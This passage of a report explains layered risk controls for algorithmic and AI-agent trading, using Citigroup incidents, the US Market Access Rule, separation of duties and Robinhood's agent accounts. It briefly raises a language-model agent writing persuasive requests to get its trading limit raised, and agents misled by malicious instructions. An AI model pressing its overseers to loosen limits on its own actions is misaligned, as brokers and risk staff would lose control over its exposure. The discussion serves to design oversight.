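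A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped the error completely. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. New York's limit was $4 billion at the time of the incident. London also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed the trading algorithm. The FCA found that this block, too, would have stopped every order in the basket if it had applied. Citigroup added both blocks eleven days after the error.

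The checks inside the algorithm acted on most of what remained, but only after trading began. One check suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold for this check from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because markets were volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. The check suspended eight orders and would have suspended more at 5%.

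The trader's choice of algorithm probably limited the sales more than any safety check did, because it spread the orders over the rest of the day. The algorithm still sold an average of about $100 million a minute, so it passed the intended $58 million within the first minute or so. An algorithm that tried to sell everything at once would have left much less time to cancel.

Two teams were supposed to watch for such problems. On one, the usual desk was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the replacement desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

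The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's notice also covers earlier incidents at the firm, which show that extra layers have drawbacks.

### What extra layers cost

Each check takes time. The Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchanges, and found that most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to trade faster. A one-millisecond check makes no difference to an agent that decides once a minute, but a market maker can lose money if the delay stops it from withdrawing an outdated quote.

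False refusals also add up. If four independent checks each refuse 1 good order in 200, together they refuse about 1 in 50. An agent that sends 500 valid orders a day would have about ten refused. Staff may then loosen the limits or ignore the alerts, including those that signal a real fault.

Limits in different layers can conflict. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price to move a position from another bank. The exchange did not accept single orders above €20 million, but Citigroup's algorithm had no check for that limit. The exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale.

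Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time for the closing auction. They missed the deadline for the second part and did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price with no matching sale to offset it. When the price fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked, but rejecting two paired orders created a new risk. Citigroup later built the exchanges' limits into its algorithm so that its software would apply them first.

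An agent that buys a stock and sells a future against it faces the same danger. If the broker rejects only one of the orders, the agent ends up with a position that its policy never chose. The mask can reduce this risk by checking both orders before the software sends either one, though one may still be filled while the other is not.

Reliance on another layer is harder to notice. In January 2021, Citigroup asked its technology team to switch off some checks in its router because the upstream algorithm already performed them. A bug also disabled the router's checks for duplicate child orders, volume and price. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped the orders by 2:45, after its systems had generated 1,066,493 of them. The firm's monitoring staff received no warning because one of the disabled checks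 would have triggered the alert.

Only the later set of checks could catch an error that arose between the two sets, so they were not redundant even though they did the same calculation. Before removing a check that looks like a duplicate, a firm can identify which faults would get past the remaining check, then test those faults with the apparent duplicate switched off.

The Chicago Fed also found that some brokers relied entirely on exchanges' checks. One exchange said it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly. A broker that relied entirely on that exchange's checks would also miss the slow build-up.

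## Who sets, changes and answers for each limit

A broker may run its checks on an exchange's software, but it can't let the exchange decide what those checks allow. The Market Access Rule puts the required checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with one narrow exception. This requirement determines who may change a limit during the trading day and whether a fund's own mask can replace the broker's checks.

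### What "direct and exclusive control" means

SEC staff say in question 10 of their guidance that the broker must be able to monitor its controls directly and that only the broker may adjust them in real time.

The broker has this control because it may have to pay when a trade goes wrong. Suppose the example fund has $62,500 of its own money at the broker and borrows another $62,500. Its agent buys 2,500 shares at $50, and bad news cuts the price to $20 before anyone can sell. The position loses $75,000, which wipes out the fund's $62,500. If the fund has no other money, the broker loses the remaining $12,500. The SEC argued that a broker with this much at stake can't leave the controls to a customer, which "in effect, would be policing itself."

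Several commenters wanted brokers to have more freedom to use customers' technology. One argued that it can work as well as a broker's own. Another proposed that a broker could buy a customer's risk system, disable the customer's access and use it to check that customer's orders. The SEC accepted that some customers have effective systems, but it barred brokers from relying on technology that the customer or its affiliates designed, built, maintain or control, so the purchased system would not qualify.

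### Changing a limit during the day

Suppose the agent reaches the $125,000 limit at 11 a.m., and the fund wants it raised to $175,000 for the afternoon. Under question 18, the broker may raise a limit that has already blocked orders if the circumstances justify it, but must follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. An independent technology vendor may enter the new limit only on the broker's specific instruction.

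The fund can ask its broker to raise the limit but can't raise it itself. The SEC expects only "appropriate broker-dealer personnel" to change the controls. A language-model agent could write persuasive requests for a higher limit, and a broker whose software granted every such request would in effect give the customer control of the limit.

FINRA has found brokers that didn't require approval for limit changes during the day, didn't record the reasons, or didn't make sure that temporary increases ended. If nobody restores the example limit, a faulty loop could place 35 orders of $5,000 the following week instead of 25. FINRA recommends a set process for requesting, approving and reviewing increases, and testing for any software meant to reverse them.

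### Whose software the broker may use

The broker can write its own checks or use tools from a software vendor, another broker or an exchange, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer.

A vendor with separate ownership still fails the independence test if it has a business relationship with the customer that could interfere with its work for the broker. In question 14, SEC staff suggest that the broker could research the vendor's ownership and business ties, follow up on anything suspicious, and ask the vendor and the customer to certify their independence. The broker can't rely on the customer's word alone. The test could become harder to apply if one AI company supplied both the customer's trading model and the broker's order-checking software.

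Exchange tools need the same scrutiny, because under question 5 a broker can't simply accept an exchange's assurance that its tool works. FINRA has criticized brokers that let exchanges or alternative trading systems set financial thresholds without the broker's involvement. A broker that used the Pearl exchange's order cap, for instance, would need to choose its own figure instead of accepting the default.

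The checks may run on the customer's premises, which can save time if the customer's servers are close to the exchange. Question 17 allows this only if the broker keeps exclusive control of the checks. SEC staff warn that this arrangement complicates compliance, because the broker has to keep verifying that nobody has tampered with them.

### What a broker may hand to another broker

The exception applies when one broker reaches the market through another. The broker with market access may allocate control over some regulatory checks to the other broker, but never over the financial checks, which include the credit threshold and the limits on price and size.

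The exception exists because the first broker may know more about who is behind the order. Suppose the example fund runs two agents, and one buys 100 shares from the other. The second broker may see only the first broker's combined trading for all its customers. The first broker can see that both orders came from the same fund, so it can better watch for wash trading. The second broker could also allocate other checks to the first, such as whether a customer is restricted from trading a particular stock.

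A broker that takes over controls from another broker must be registered, have better access to the customer's information, and not be trading for its own account. The two brokers also need a written contract that lists each allocated control. SEC staff think existing clearing agreements are probably too vague for this purpose. The broker that allocated the controls must keep reviewing the other broker's work, and it remains ultimately responsible if a control fails.

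The example fund isn't a registered broker-dealer, so its broker can't allocate any of these controls to it.

### Whether a customer's mask can count

The rule and the staff guidance don't mention action masks or learned policies, so applying them to either is an inference. Because a fund designs, maintains and controls its own mask, its broker can't count the mask as one of the required checks, however reliable it is. But the SEC expressly allows customers to have stricter controls than their broker's, so the fund can keep the mask as an extra safeguard.

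The broker couldn't justify a $50 million threshold by pointing out that a mask limits the agent to 2,000 shares. The same reasoning applies when a language model trades through a restricted order tool.

A broker might try to solve this by supplying the mask. The broker would then need exclusive control over code inside the fund's trading program, including the position record that the code reads. Even that wouldn't be enough, because a mask can't catch errors in the software that writes the order.

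Under Question 19, the broker may also use third-party controls outside its exclusive control, provided that they don't replace the required ones. For example, an independent service could warn the broker when the fund's agent starts trading unusually fast.

### Who controls each layer

The table shows the arrangement for the example fund in the United States, assuming that its broker is a member of the exchange.

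| Layer | Who sets the limit | Who can change it during the day | Information available | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, through its mask | The fund | The fund | The fund's record of its positions and open orders | The fund, which takes the loss |
| Fund's order checker | The fund | The fund, preferably its risk staff | Finished orders, and positions at any broker that the fund connects | The fund, which takes the loss |
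| Broker's gateway | The broker | Only the broker, or an independent vendor on its specific instruction | The fund's orders through that broker | The broker, which answers to regulators |
| Exchange's price band | The exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | Nobody at the fund or broker; a formula moves it | Recent trade prices | The exchange |
| Exchange's optional size and credit limits | The broker | The broker | The broker's orders on that exchange | The broker, if it uses them as required checks |

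The legal duty and the financial loss can fall on different firms. Suppose a faulty mask lets the agent buy 2,300 shares at $50. The fund has exceeded its own cap and takes any loss, but the broker has done nothing wrong, because the position is within its $125,000 limit. If the gateway then lets the position reach 3,000 shares because the broker never connected the threshold to an automatic block, the broker has violated the rule even if the position makes a profit.

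EU rules on direct electronic access, the EU's term for this kind of arrangement, spread the duty more widely than the American rule, which leaves a fund's mask and checker voluntary. Under RTS 6, a fund that is an investment firm answers for its own checks, and its access provider answers for a separate set. For other funds, only the access provider is responsible, which is closer to the American rule.

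### When the broker runs its own agent

If a broker-dealer trains the example agent and trades with its own money, the rule still applies, and the exposure limit becomes a capital threshold. But the mask, the order checker and the gateway all belong to one firm, so the ban on relying on a customer's technology no longer requires them to be separate.

The firm could argue that its mask counts as a required check because it is under the firm's direct and exclusive control. This argument is stronger than it would be for a customer's mask, but the mask would still miss errors introduced after it runs. The firm needs a check after the last program that can create or change an order, just as Knight Capital needed one.

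It also matters who controls that check. If the traders who profit from the agent can raise the capital threshold, they may do so when the agent is doing well and its positions are getting large. The firm can restore some of the missing separation by dividing the work:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Train the policy and maintain its mask | Trading desk |
| Request a higher capital threshold | Trading desk |
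| Approve and enter the change | Risk staff |
| Review the reasons afterwards | A supervisor who didn't approve it |

This adapts FINRA's recommendations for temporary credit increases to a firm's own agent. The software has to enforce the division, so neither the trading desk nor the agent should have a login that can change the gateway. The risk staff also need their own position record to avoid the shared failures described in the previous section.

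Retraining needs a similar handover, because a retrained policy may trade much faster or hold larger positions even if nobody has changed a limit. The desk should tell the risk staff before it deploys the new policy, so they can decide whether the old threshold still makes sense.

Even with this separation, the traders and the risk staff work for the same executives. A broker can refuse a fund's request because the broker's own money is at risk and it doesn't share the fund's trading profits. Inside one firm, the person who must refuse may report to someone whose bonus depends on the firm's trading profits.

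The rule requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them. Some commenters wanted a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the firm's most senior management to be responsible. Certification gives the chief executive a reason to support the risk staff, but an annual signature can't stop a bad decision during the trading day.

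The firm could also put the agent in an affiliated broker-dealer that trades through the firm. The affiliate would then be a customer, and under question 10 the firm can't give it control over the checks. The only exception, for regulatory controls, doesn't cover a broker trading for its own account. This arrangement makes the legal boundary clearer, although both companies still have the same owner.

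### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood (2026), a US broker for retail investors, announced on May 27 that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The customer opens the account, deposits money and gives the agent instructions. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI supplies the model, and Robinhood provides the tools the agent uses to place orders.

The agent can see balances, past trades and other information in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the dedicated account, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. If the customer deposits $5,000 into it and the agent can only buy shares without borrowing, the customer can't lose more than $5,000. The customer sets this limit and can raise it at any time by depositing more.

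The deposit limits the total loss but not the number of trades, so a faulty agent could still lose much of the money to trading costs. Customers get a notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent, but a sleeping customer may not notice the problem until morning.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes an early set of tools that could place orders only to buy shares or to sell shares the customer owned. The lack of an options tool was an in-policy limit that Robinhood controlled. One tool simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool places the order. The documentation doesn't say the simulation is required. If an agent can skip it, the warnings are weaker than a soft block.

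Robinhood has since extended the accounts to options and crypto, while it was still rolling out its feature for approving trades, according to Finder. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If it allowed agents to use those strategies, the deposit would no longer cap the loss.

In late September, Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would get access, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for outside agents. Users of the in-app agents can limit how much the agent trades at a time and require it to ask for approval. A limit of $200 per trade would still let an agent spend $5,000 in 25 trades, so it works best alongside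 a limit on total spending.

Robinhood tells customers that they are responsible for their agents' trades, and that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. It also says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, which could help settle a dispute after the trade.

These terms may affect whether Robinhood or the customer pays for a bad trade, but they can't remove a broker's duties under the Market Access Rule. Roberts says the wider question of legal liability is unresolved. Robinhood says that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend.

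Robinhood may also not be the firm that runs the Market Access Rule checks. If a retail broker sends an agent's order to a wholesaler that passes it on to an exchange as a member, the wholesaler runs the checks. The wholesaler's credit threshold covers the retail broker's combined orders, so a single agent with $5,000 would barely count toward it.

For a retail agent, the limits that matter most are probably the account balance and the size limit the customer chose. The wholesaler's checks on price and order size could still catch a serious error, but its credit threshold wouldn't protect one customer's savings.

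Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* lists similar products from Public, Coinbase and SoFi that appeared between the end of March and late June.

### What House members asked the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these services and asked for answers by July 31. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), repeats the wording of Robinhood's disclaimer without naming the company.

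Several questions concern who controls the limits and who is responsible when they fail:

- Has the SEC required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, or procedures for approving trades?
- Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's legal duties?
- What liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or investment adviser?

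The Market Access Rule, which the letter doesn't mention, partly answers the first two questions. A broker with market access must have an exposure threshold and limits on order size, whatever software its customer uses. But the rule doesn't require a funding limit for each agent or human approval of each trade. It also places no duties on an AI developer that isn't a broker-dealer, so the last two questions depend on other laws.

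The members also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way, whether false information or malicious instructions could mislead them, and whether the SEC has enough legal authority or needs new legislation.

*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by August 13, and none appears to have followed. In October the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which tell firms what its inspectors plan to review. *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the priorities call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", in line with a September executive order. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that inspectors will look at threats from the technology and at whether brokers act in retail customers'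 best interest. Examination priorities don't create new rules or settle who is liable for an agent's trades.

FINRA had addressed agents in January, before Robinhood's launch. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents, including systems that devise strategies and execute trades, and invites brokers to discuss their plans as FINRA develops future guidance. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) adds no requirements but reminds brokers that existing rules still apply when they use AI. Both focus on agents that brokers use in their own businesses, so they are more relevant to a broker-dealer running its own agent than to a customer who connects an outside agent.
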